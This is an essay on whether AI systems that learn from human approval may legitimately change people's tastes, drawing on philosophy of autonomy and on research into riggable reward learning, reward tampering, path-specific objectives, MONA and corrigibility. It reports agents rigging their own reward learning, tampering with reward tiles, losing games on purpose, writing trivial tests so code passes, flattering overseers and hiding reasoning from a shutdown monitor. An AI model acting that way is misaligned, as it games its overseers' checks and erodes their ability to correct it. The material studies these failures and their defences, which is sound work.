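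If prose is like this, we can't ask what ornate prose is worth to Ruth apart from any sensibility she might have. In January she couldn't hear the rhythm of a long sentence, so she had no response to it that could be right or wrong. By June she can hear it and has standards for judging it, both acquired through the same reading. The company is unsure which row of the table is correct, and there may be no correct number for any row to match.

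Ruth could still be wrong. *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and 'Des Cannibales'* quotes a passage in which Wiggins asks whether "man is the measure" makes what to say about someone's action a matter of stipulation. He thinks that's implausible. He adds that even if people invented morality, one invented code needn't be as good as another. Similarly, an experienced reader could show Ruth that a metaphor she admired contradicts itself, and she might see the problem and change her mind. That reader's sensibility has a history too, but Ruth would still have corrected a mistake. So sensibility theory supports the claim that nobody can find the facts from outside every sensibility, but not the broader claim that there are no facts to find.

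The approval loop makes this kind of refinement harder to trust. Literary taste usually develops among many readers and writers who disagree with each other. After enough rounds of the loop, the prose and the raters' taste will match, whether the result is a worthwhile new style or a shared mannerism. The company therefore can't take the raters' satisfaction as evidence that they have become better readers.

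Other philosophers, including Simon Blackburn, one of McDowell's main opponents, think noticing and liking are less closely connected. Blackburn sharply distinguishes describing something from taking an attitude to it. If he is right, the company can examine the two separately. It could ask raters to mark the stressed syllables in a sentence or explain what a metaphor refers to, and see whether they do better than the control group. If they do, the system has taught them something. But two people can hear the same rhythm and only one of them enjoy it, so a listening test won't show whether enjoying it is good.

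The constitutive claim also has a limited range. It is plausible for prose, humour and perhaps much of ethics, but whether a program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's sensibility.

### Finding out what one already valued

Ruth might object that she always loved rich prose and that the job only helped her find out. People often talk this way. They say they thought they wanted to practise law until they tried it and found it dull, or that an ambition they pursued for years was really their parents'. They are describing beliefs about their own values, and these beliefs can be wrong and can improve.

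On this view, Ruth's pleasure in a passage is evidence of what she values, and she can weigh it like other evidence and sometimes discount it. Someone who enjoys a dish and then feels sick on learning that it contains ant larvae may decide that her disgust is just a reflex about insects, and that she has nothing against the dish. Similarly, Ruth might discount her pleasure in ornate passages if she suspects that she likes them only because they are familiar. If she still feels that pleasure when she reads unfamiliar ornate writers, she has a better case that she learned something about herself.

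This reply would give a value learner a fact to aim at and a way to look for it. We can also test it to some extent, because a value that Ruth already held should have left traces before the job began. Perhaps she underlined the florid passages in her novels when she was sixteen. If years of old books and letters show nothing of the kind, that makes it more likely that she acquired the value rather than discovered it.

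But learning implies a fact that one's beliefs can get closer to, and people's desires can keep shifting as they think and gain experience, without settling on anything. Ruth's feeling of discovery isn't much evidence either, since Bob would presumably say he had discovered something too. And when Ruth explains away some pleasures but not others, she has to decide which causes to discount, and that is the same normative choice as in step 6. She discounts familiarity but not a trained ear, even though months of reading the model's prose produced both. The reply works best when her earlier and later selves would agree on what to discount.

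### Judging a taste by where it came from

A simpler complaint about Ruth's June taste is that it came from a system trained to win her approval. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, one that uses the origin of a belief or value to undermine it. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines debunking arguments that appeal to evolution.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, but then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, according to the evolutionary argument, our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them and it doesn't track moral truth.

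We can make the same argument about Ruth. Training on approval shaped her taste, and such training favours whatever raters approve of, whether or not it is well written. So her taste for ornate prose is unjustified.

This argument may discredit too many judgements. Ruth's January taste came partly from a newspaper and from publishers who wanted to sell books, and natural selection presumably helped shape her capacity to enjoy language. If such origins are enough to discredit a judgement, they discredit her January judgement as well as her June one, along with the company's judgement that the system corrupted her.

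Dale and Saad describe an "Ambitious" version of the evolutionary argument, which concludes that all our values are mistaken beyond correction. We can't avoid this conclusion by building an AI system that follows the true moral theory, whatever that is, because our belief that a system should follow it is one of the values the argument challenges. Some philosophers reject evolutionary debunking because it would also undermine too many other beliefs. Dale and Saad suggest that when an argument challenges a very large share of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to overhaul the beliefs.

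Arguments with a narrower target avoid this problem. Dale and Saad mention philosophers who use evolution to argue only against egoism, or only against our bias towards our own species. They can still rely on their other values to say what should replace the ones they reject. A narrow argument about Ruth might concern only the passages that open with a compliment to the reader. We know why she likes them, and she would not call flattery a literary merit in either January or June, so she can discount its effect by her own standards.

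So the origin of a taste doesn't settle whether the taste has authority, but it does matter, especially when the process that produced the taste was insensitive to merit. Training on approval is more like the pill in this respect than a literature course is, because a teacher usually tries to pick good books and can defend her choices. But it is only partly like the pill, since raters often approve of an answer because it is better. Judging how well approval tracks merit in prose requires a view about which prose has merit.

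Sharon Street, another philosopher whom Dale and Saad discuss, uses the evolutionary argument to support constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual moral attitudes. Dale and Saad compare these facts to facts about etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk table manners by explaining how they arose, because our attitudes settle what counts as good manners.

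A crude version of this view would favor the company, because if attitudes alone make prose good, then a system that gets everyone to love ornate prose has made ornate prose good. A constructivist can avoid this by designing a procedure that excludes attitudes with the wrong sort of history, but she then needs to say which histories are wrong.

### How much can be separated

Some influences are much easier to remove than others. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A craving prompted by a late-night feed will often pass by morning, and the user can then say what she thinks of it. If a system has misled her about how to reach a goal, someone else can correct the facts. But if it has changed her values, she has fewer unaffected standards for judging the change.

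A single effect can also have several causes. Suppose the company repeats its experiment with two more groups. One reads the model's prose with the compliments to the reader cut out, and reaches 6.5 instead of 7. The other reads the same edited passages, is also corrected of the false belief that a famous novelist wrote some of them, and reaches 6. Flattery then accounts for half a point of the original 2-point effect, and the false belief accounts for another half point. The remaining point, from 5 to 6, comes with better results on tests of rhythm and metaphor.

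The company can discount the half-points for flattery and false belief. This is a normative choice, but hardly anyone will dispute it. Ruth would have agreed to it in January and still agrees in June. Most readers who have never used the system would agree too, and it's important to ask them because agreement means less if the same system has influenced everyone who agrees.

The last point is harder because Ruth's January and June judgements conflict over it. The company could measure it more precisely with another control group, but still wouldn't know whether to trust her January judgements or her June ones.

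## Learning rules that the system cannot steer

The company could train its system so that changing Ruth's taste earns no reward. The aim would be to keep her earlier and later judgements from conflicting more, rather than to choose between them.

A system that acts while it is still learning what to pursue can have an incentive to steer that learning. If it will collect whatever reward it ends up learning about, and some rewards are easier to earn than others, it does better by learning an easy one. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this conflict between learning future values and acting on present ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out which kinds of learning allow it.

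### A child asks for career advice

Their main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. She asks one of her parents, who always gives a definite answer, and she treats that answer as settling what she should aim for. Banking is the easier aim, so she will score 10 if she learns that she should be a banker and 1 if she learns that she should be a doctor. A child who cares only about her score will hope the parent says "banker".

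A learning process, written ρ, takes a complete history h of actions and observations and gives a probability for each possible reward function R:

P(R | h, ρ)

For the child, a history is something like "asked mother, heard banker". After any history with "banker" in it, the banker's reward function, R_B, has probability 1. After any history with "doctor" in it, the doctor's reward function, R_D, has probability 1. This rule never changes, but whether she can steer it depends on what she believes about her parents before she asks:

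| What the child believes beforehand | If she asks her mother | If she asks her father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | 50% banker | 50% banker | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to favour either career, whatever the other thinks | 50% banker | 50% banker | unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor" | 100% banker | 0% banker | riggable |

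In the bottom row, the child determines her career by choosing which parent to ask. She asks her mother and scores 10, but she learns nothing, because she already knew how both parents would answer.

Armstrong and colleagues call a process unriggable if the agent's choices can't shift the expected result. In symbols, the following sum has to come out the same for every policy π, meaning every way of choosing actions:

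Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e_ρ(h), where e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

Here h_m is the history so far, ξ is the agent's initial beliefs about the world, and h runs over all the ways the episode could end. The term e_ρ(h) is the average of the reward functions, weighted by each one's probability after h. In the bottom row, the sum is R_B if the child asks her mother and R_D if she asks her father, so the process is riggable. In the other two rows, it is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent she asks.

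A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent's actions only help to discover those facts. Formally, there has to be a rule η that assigns reward functions to possible worlds μ, such that:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The history then matters only as evidence about which world the agent is in. When the parents agree, the rule is easy to write. The child should be a banker in the world where both parents favour banking, and a doctor in the world where both favour medicine. She can find out which world she is in by asking either parent.

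No such rule exists when the parents make up their minds independently. In one possible world, the mother favours banking and the father favours medicine. A child who asks her mother there becomes certain that she should be a banker, so η would have to assign banking to that world. If she asks her father instead, she becomes certain that she should be a doctor, so η would have to assign medicine to the same world. Her choice of parent decides her career in that world, even though she couldn't have known beforehand which career it would lead to.

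### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggability is not enough, even though the child in the middle row can't push the odds in her favour. Armstrong and colleagues show why with a chess program. A coin toss decides which side the program plays. On heads it plays white and earns 1 if white wins, and on tails it plays black and earns 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the program can flip a switch that swaps the two rewards but not the sides.

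The chance of ending up with the "white wins" reward is 50% with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. But flipping the switch reverses which reward the program learns, so it will earn its reward when its opponent wins. Losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the best policy is to flip the switch and then play badly.

A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and that asking her mother loses her a point. Asking her mother then gets her 9 instead of 10 by the banker's standard, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. It is worse by either standard, but she will do it anyway, because she compares 9 as a banker with 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes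 such a choice. They also prove that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. Constructing it may require enlarging the set of possible worlds, but this doesn't change the agent's predictions about what it will observe.

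This theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rule it constructs can assign a reward that no parent asked for. For the child with independent parents, that reward is 1½R_B − ½R_D, which the rule assigns to the world where both parents favour banking. It assigns ½R_B + ½R_D to each world where they disagree. If her mother says "banker", her father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the two rewards average to R_B, as they should.

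The constructed process leads to the same best behaviour as the original, so the chess program has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also flips the switch and loses on purpose. A process can therefore pass the stricter test and still produce the behaviour that the test was supposed to exclude, if the rule η is strange enough. How useful the property is depends on which facts someone chooses to put into η.

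### Asking what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with an envelope that contains a description of the system's reward. If the system has to maximise the reward that somebody wrote down an hour ago, it can't affect that description. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can replace the description with its own. If it has to maximise what people would have written by then if they had never switched it on, it can still tamper with the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what they would have written.

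To apply the idea generally, designers pick a default policy π, a fixed way of behaving that they don't optimise. The rule η then gives each possible world the reward function that the original process would have learned there under the default policy:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The researchers tested this in a simulated version of the parent example, on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks neither parent treats the banker's and doctor's reward functions as equally likely.

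The default policy walks east to the mother, so the correct career is whatever she says or would say. A standard agent accepts the answer of the first parent it asks, while the counterfactual agent works out what the mother would have said under the default policy. The researchers trained each kind of agent 1,000 times in each setting. The values of the best policies were:

| What the parents will say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
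|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent already knows what its mother will say, but it can't value the money at the full 10 until it hears her answer. It therefore walks over to ask her, then walks back to the money. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

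When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent does not ask either of them. Until it hears an answer, it values the money at 5, half of the possible 10, so it takes the money and scores itself 4.9 after a penalty of 0.1 for moving. Judged by the mother's answer, the money is worth nothing and the agent's score is -0.1.

When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer. This saves two moves, but the agent pursues the wrong prize whenever the parents disagree.

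These results show the pathologies clearly, but "correct" here means only that the default policy happens to walk east. If the researchers had chosen one that walks west, the father's answer would have been correct. The standard agent would then have earned its full 5.2 in the third row and ended up with worthless money in the top row. The method prevents the agent from choosing between its parents by having the designers choose instead.

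In Ruth's case, the designers might pick a default policy under which the model writes nothing. The system would then have to predict what she would think in June had she never read its prose. In effect, it would serve the taste of the control group, who gave ornate passages 5 out of 10 rather than the raters' 7, even if the raters had learned to read better. The choice of default policy has already decided whose judgement counts.

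### Which causal path each method cuts

We can compare these methods by drawing arrows from a system's actions, through parts of the world, to its reward. If a path runs through a person's opinions, the system has a control incentive over those opinions, meaning that it could earn more reward by changing them. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) discuss a system that maximises clicks. What it shows people affects their opinions, which affect what they click, so it has an incentive to influence what they think. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system may have such an incentive without acting on it.

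*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams for systems that might tamper with their own reward. In one simulated world, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent visits her. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the reward function directly. An ordinary agent sets the reward function to favour both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

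The agent's actions can affect its reward through the state of the world, as when it moves a diamond to the goal, or through the reward function, as when it steps on the tiles. Counterfactual reward modelling calculates the reward from the diamonds' actual positions, but uses the reward function that the agent would have had under a safe default policy. This removes the causal link from the actual reward function to the reward. If the safe policy is to visit the user and stay with her, the agent can predict that she would have corrected its reward function to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds and has nothing to gain from stepping on the tiles.

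The agent still has an incentive to learn more about the counterfactual reward function. Designers usually want this incentive, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it could lead an agent to interrogate its user by force.

Their result also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is plausible when the reward function is a file on a computer, but not when it is a person's taste. If Ruth starts to love ornate prose, she may buy different books and persuade her editor to commission more of it. The extra commissions might then increase the reward of the company's system, so the system's actions would still affect its reward by changing her taste.

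Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cut the path earlier. They divide the world into a robust part and a delicate part, which is anything that is easy to harm on purpose and hard to specify a good reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. To score an action, the designers calculate the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. The calculation therefore leaves out any effect the action has on the delicate part, whether direct or through the robust part.

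Because the arrows from the delicate part to the reward stay, a system trained this way can still give Ruth plain prose because she likes it. But if a passage would make her fonder of ornate prose next month, the calculation leaves out the higher ratings that would follow, so they don't lead training to favour the passage.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treat counterfactual reward modelling as a special case of this approach. They also describe simpler ways to fill in the delicate part when designers can't simulate a default policy. Designers can assume a rule for how people's tastes naturally develop, or freeze those tastes at their current values. For Ruth's fellow raters, freezing would mean using their January score of 4 instead of the control group's 5. All these choices remove the incentive to change people's tastes, but they lead to different conclusions about what to write.

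### Pushing someone into the river

In one of their tests, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and an ordinary agent barges them into the river to get past. With a path-specific objective, the designers score each action as if the person stayed where they are, so barging them doesn't count as clearing the path, and the agent takes the long way.

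If the person falls into the river for some other reason, though, the agent takes the short way. It does this even if it knocked them in by accident, as it sometimes did when the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt regard this as a strength, because the agent can adapt to changes in the world. This adaptability is more worrying when the delicate part is somebody's taste. A system could change Ruth's taste by accident, then take the new taste as its starting point and serve that.

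Their other test simulated a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing people the topics they already liked.

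So the method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and other people pull them in different directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

The experiments on people give some reason to doubt that removing the incentive to influence people is enough to protect other judgements. Glickman and Sharot trained their network only to match people's answers about faces, with no reward for influencing anyone, but new participants still became more likely to see sadness. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people became less satisfied with their friends, although the chatbots had no incentive to cause this. The rules in this section would not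 have prevented these effects, because there was no incentive to remove.

A system can also influence people in systematically harmful ways without any incentive to do so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt imagine a user whose most interesting content would also radicalise him. A recommender that selects content only to interest him today will push him towards extremism just as steadily as one that has an incentive to radicalise him.

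Ordinary RLHF creates little long-term incentive for these rules to remove, because a passage gets no credit for the higher ratings Ruth gives in later rounds. Her taste can still drift between rounds. The rules would help more with a system that learns continuously, or one whose developers reward it for keeping users satisfied over many months.

### Short-sighted training

An easier way to remove long-term incentives is to train a system to look only one step ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a system on immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful each step will be later. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing how the step turns out. The system can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer expects their steps to be useful.

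The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write tests for a programming task and then write code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that nearly any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. This is better evidence than an experiment on a grid of squares, though the task had only two steps. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for systems at the time, because it might also stop a system from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

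MONA would remove the reward for changing Ruth's taste now to get better ratings next month. It wouldn't stop a passage from flattering her as she reads it. The MONA paper acknowledges that the method leaves an incentive to manipulate the overseer within a single step, and gives sycophancy as an example.

### Corrections and teaching

All the counterfactual methods need someone to decide in advance what the system should treat as given. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. They also note that designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. The company would have to define what counts as Ruth's judgement, which is no easier.

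Fixing things in advance can also make a system ignore good corrections. Suppose that after four months of reading, Ruth notices that the model's metaphors often contradict themselves, and complains. She wouldn't have noticed if she had never read the model's prose, so a system that serves that hypothetical Ruth could ignore the complaint, even though the real Ruth is right. Everitt and colleagues recognise the general problem, and suggest designing the system so that it also has no incentive to stop people from changing how it learns.

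*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) develops a way to make a system accept such changes. The system can refuse any update without penalty, so it gains nothing by working to block one. The method then rewards each action with the value it would have had if the system had refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. This worked in simulated grid worlds, and a prompt-only version made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

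The company could use this to make the system accept its corrections. But the new goal rewards the same actions as the old one, except that it also rewards accepting updates. If the old goal rewarded the system for changing Ruth's taste, the new one will too, and the updates may then come from someone whose taste the system has already changed.

Removing the incentive also has a drawback when the influence would have been good. A tutor whose pay doesn't depend on what her pupils learn might still teach them well, but her pay doesn't encourage it. Similarly, if the designers classify all of Ruth's taste as delicate, training won't favour a passage that teaches her to follow a difficult metaphor over one that doesn't. They could try to reward the system for improving her knowledge and remove only the reward for changing what she likes. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions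 (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that it's very hard to find a principled line between changing people's goals by giving them information or advice and changing them by manipulation. Learning to hear the rhythm of a long sentence may be part of learning to like it, so the designers would have to decide whether to reward the system for teaching Ruth to hear that rhythm.

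## Legitimate change and idealised judgement

Even if a system has no incentive to change Ruth's taste, someone must still decide which of her judgements it should take as given. A company that trusts her January judgement, or her June one, needs a reason for choosing that date. Philosophers have tried to avoid choosing a date in two ways. Some look at how her taste changed and grant the new taste authority if the process was acceptable. Others ask what she would think if she knew more and reasoned better.

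### Three people who come to love jazz

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that people's values change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect them. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns how a government gets and uses its power. An elected government can pass a foolish law and still be legitimate. Ammann likewise asks how a person came to hold new values, rather than whether those values are better. Answering the second question would require first deciding which values to judge them by.

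In one of her examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he's missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves the music as much as the friend who took him does. In another, Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joined a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Most people will think something went wrong in Elsa's case. The problem can't be the love of jazz itself, because Daniel has that too.

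Ammann thinks the difference is self-determination. Daniel chose to start, and he could have stopped, slowed down or changed direction at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to turn back.

Ammann thinks the change in Finley's case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. A recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is going to jazz concerts and reading books about jazz. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, the platform had commercial reasons for showing the videos, and such feeds can be hard to stop watching.

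Ruth has more in common with Finley than with the others. She could have resigned, but taking the job didn't mean she had agreed to develop a taste for ornate prose. She may also have noticed the change too late to do anything about it, and being able to resign is little help to someone who doesn't know her taste is changing.

Self-determination is also harder to define than Daniel's case suggests. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, sets out a dilemma for anyone who claims to have given herself new values. If the new values follow from her old ones, she hasn't changed and has only worked out what she was already committed to. If they don't follow, it's hard to see how the change could be her own doing. Callard answers that people can act on an inkling of a value they can't yet fully grasp, and Ammann adopts this answer. Daniel had such an inkling when he suspected there was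 more to jazz than he could hear, but Ruth may have had none in January.

The criterion also rejects some changes that people would welcome. Some changes of character may be safer if the person can't stop halfway, as with crossing a rope bridge. The criterion would forbid pressing a button that turned everyone against war, unless the process let people back out. Ammann accepts these results because she thinks abandoning the criterion would risk much worse.

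Kanwal and Tran propose limits that a company could apply without deciding whether each change is legitimate. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, then cap the total divergence over some period and how fast it grows. The company would need both caps. Suppose the gap between Ruth's group and the control group grows steadily to 2 points over six months. The monthly gaps are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 4/3, 5/3 and 2, for a total of 7. If the whole change happened in the last month, the total would be only 2, although Ruth would have had much less chance to notice and object.

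Slow change gives people time to correct course, but the caps would slow a good teacher as much as a flatterer. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline may be a human tutor, not minimal intervention. The company could use that baseline only if it already knew its system was educating Ruth.

### Keeping people as they are

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper that makes the same argument as Ammann's sequence, says AI systems must also not prevent legitimate changes. A company that avoids changing anyone, out of caution, could still violate this requirement. A society that systematically stopped people like Daniel from exploring new music would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives, even if it left everyone's values unchanged.

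Ammann's explanation of how AI might do this builds on value collapse, an idea she takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Once a school sums up its students' education in a grade average, students and teachers pay more attention to what goes into the average and less to curiosity or wisdom, so they miss the experiences that would have helped them see that the average was leaving something out. A hiring system that screens applications against fixed criteria does something similar when it discards an unusual candidate who would have made a human recruiter rethink the job. And an assistant that suggests hobbies based on what someone already likes makes him less likely to discover one he couldn't have imagined liking.

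A reward model is an explicit measure of what people value. If the company treats Ruth's January scores as a fixed measure of her taste, its system will keep giving her plain prose, and she may never learn to appreciate the rhythm of long sentences. Her preferences will look stable partly because the system withheld anything that might have changed them.

This doesn't mean the system has to offer her everything. Failing to introduce someone to jazz doesn't usually wrong them. The objection is much stronger when people get most of their reading, music and advice through systems that all work this way, because they have few other places to look.

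### Sour grapes

Preferences can also change without anyone trying to change them. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter from 1983, Elster (2016) discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they're sour. If social policy only has to satisfy people's wants, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them.

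Elster calls such preferences adaptive. They matter for value learning because a system can affect the options people have. Suppose, after several rounds of training, the company's model hardly ever writes a plain passage. Ruth might decide that plain prose was never much good, and the next reward model would record her as satisfied with what she gets.

People also adjust to their limits deliberately and sensibly. A dancer with a bad knee might teach herself to love choreography. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't think it threatens autonomy in the way that sour grapes does. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks for the difference between the two. It can't be that the fox's preference has causes, because the dancer's has causes too. It also can't be that the fox's preference formed unconsciously, because hunger does too, and nobody thinks hunger threatens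 autonomy.

Colburn answers that the explanation for the fox's preference has to stay hidden from the fox. If the fox realised he was calling the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing it for that reason. The dancer, though, can know exactly why she turned to choreography and still love it. Colburn calls the fox's kind of influence covert, and he thinks it undermines autonomy because the fox hasn't really decided for himself what to want.

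The company could roughly test for covert influence by telling Ruth that its model stopped offering plain passages shortly before she began to dislike them, then seeing whether she still dislikes them. The wording might affect her answer. The test would also miss open manipulation, as it would if Elsa's cult drugged her with her full knowledge.

### Wanting to want something

In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed that whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether they endorse it, not on where it came from. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, and second-order desires about those desires, such as wanting not to want it. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes his craving didn't move him. Frankfurt thinks the addict can sensibly describe the craving as a force other than his own. By this standard, Ruth's taste for ornate prose is her own if she wants to have it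 and be guided by it.

This gives the expected answer for Daniel, and for Elsa if she secretly resents her love of jazz. But a competent cult would also teach Elsa to be proud of loving jazz, and she would then pass the test because of the manipulation. The same problem can arise without a cult, as in an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that Colburn discusses. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. This second-order desire comes from her oppressive upbringing. Friedman suggests that she may be more autonomous if she follows her first-order desire and leaves the dishes.

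Endorsement becomes circular when the same influence produced both the preference and the approval of it. Ruth's approval in June can give authority to her new taste only if the approval itself has authority, but the same six months shaped both. We could ask whether she also endorses her approval, but the system might have shaped that answer too, and the same problem applies to any further endorsement.

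Frankfurt first tried to stop this regress by saying that a person can commit herself decisively to one of her desires. Gary Watson objected that simply forbidding further questions is arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Frankfurt came to put more weight on wholeheartedness, which roughly means that the person has no remaining conflict about the desire. This explains why Ruth might stop asking whether to endorse her taste. But it doesn't show that she's right to stop, and a thorough manipulator would also want to leave her free of that conflict.

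Endorsement can still be good evidence when it draws on standards that the influence didn't change. If the job didn't change Ruth's dislike of being tricked, and she doesn't feel tricked after learning how the company trained its model, her endorsement is some evidence. Her disapproval would be stronger evidence, since it would be strange to train a system on a taste she wants to lose.

### Asking whether she would have resisted

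John Christman takes the history of a desire into account. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that Christman set out in 1991. They require that the person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance doesn't count if something was inhibiting her reflection. She must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception when she reflects.

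In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) sets out Christman's 2009 version, which concerns a person's basic values and commitments. She must be competent to act on them and generally able to reflect on them. We then imagine her thinking critically about a value and how she came to have it, at length, under a variety of conditions and with nothing distorting her reflection. She is autonomous if she wouldn't then feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

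Elsa's love of jazz can fail this test even while she is proud of it, so long as she would be horrified to learn what the cult had done. The test is less clear about milder reactions. Quante notes that Christman seems to rule out only deep alienation, the sort that leaves someone without a minimally settled sense of herself. A value would then pass even if its holder were uneasy about how she acquired it. But if any unease were enough for a value to fail, hardly anyone would be autonomous.

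The most difficult case is an Elsa who learns everything about the cult, thinks it over for years, and is grateful. Christman has to accept her love of jazz unless something is distorting her reflection. If we say the cult is still distorting it, because the cult gave her the standards by which she forgives it, then those standards need an acceptable history too. To check, we have to imagine her reflecting on them, which she can do only by using other standards, and those have a history too. The historical test therefore starts its own regress, which runs back to early childhood, when she couldn't reflect on anything, unless we accept some standard without testing its history.

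Quante suggests treating people as autonomous unless there's a particular reason to doubt it. If we do, the regress never starts, because nobody has to prove that all of Elsa's standards were formed legitimately. But someone still has to decide which reasons are good enough. A cult's use of drugs is surely a good enough reason, but people will disagree about an engaging video feed.

We could also object to what Elsa values, regardless of how she came to value it. Christman calls this approach perfectionism and rejects it. A review of his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a military code that demands unconditional obedience. A perfectionist can say that someone who lives by this code isn't autonomous, even if he wholeheartedly affirms it after long reflection. This approach would settle cases quickly, but it requires a view about which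 values are compatible with autonomy. Judging the process was attractive because it might not require such a view.

Here is how the four tests treat Daniel, Elsa while the cult's methods are working on her, and Elsa after she has learned the truth and approved of it:

| Test | Daniel | Elsa in the cult | Elsa, who later approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ammann:** could the person direct or stop the change? | Legitimate | Illegitimate | Illegitimate, as her approval came too late to direct anything |
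| **Colburn:** does the influence depend on staying hidden? | No | Yes, if the truth would end her love of jazz | No, since her love of jazz survived the truth |
| **Frankfurt:** does the person stand behind the desire? | Yes | Perhaps, if the cult taught her to be proud of it | Yes |
| **Christman:** would she accept it after undistorted reflection on its history? | Yes | No, if the truth would horrify her | Yes, unless the cult is still distorting her reflection |

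The tests give different results mostly in the last column. I think part of the disagreement goes away once we ask what her approval is meant to justify. If a friend wants to buy the grateful Elsa a birthday present, he should probably buy her jazz records. But it doesn't follow that the cult treated her acceptably or that it may recruit her sister. Similarly, Ruth's new taste could be the right guide to what she reads in the evening without justifying the company in changing other readers the same way.

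### Recognising a good process in a conversation

Researchers have begun to look for illegitimate influence in real conversations with language models. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses the category "value judgement distortion" for cases where the AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect her "authentic values". For example, the AI might give a confident moral verdict that she adopts uncritically.

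A classifier can look for confident verdicts and for signs that the user questioned them. But people don't state their authentic values in a transcript, so whoever applies the category has to infer them. A label meant to describe the user therefore partly reflects the classifier's judgement.

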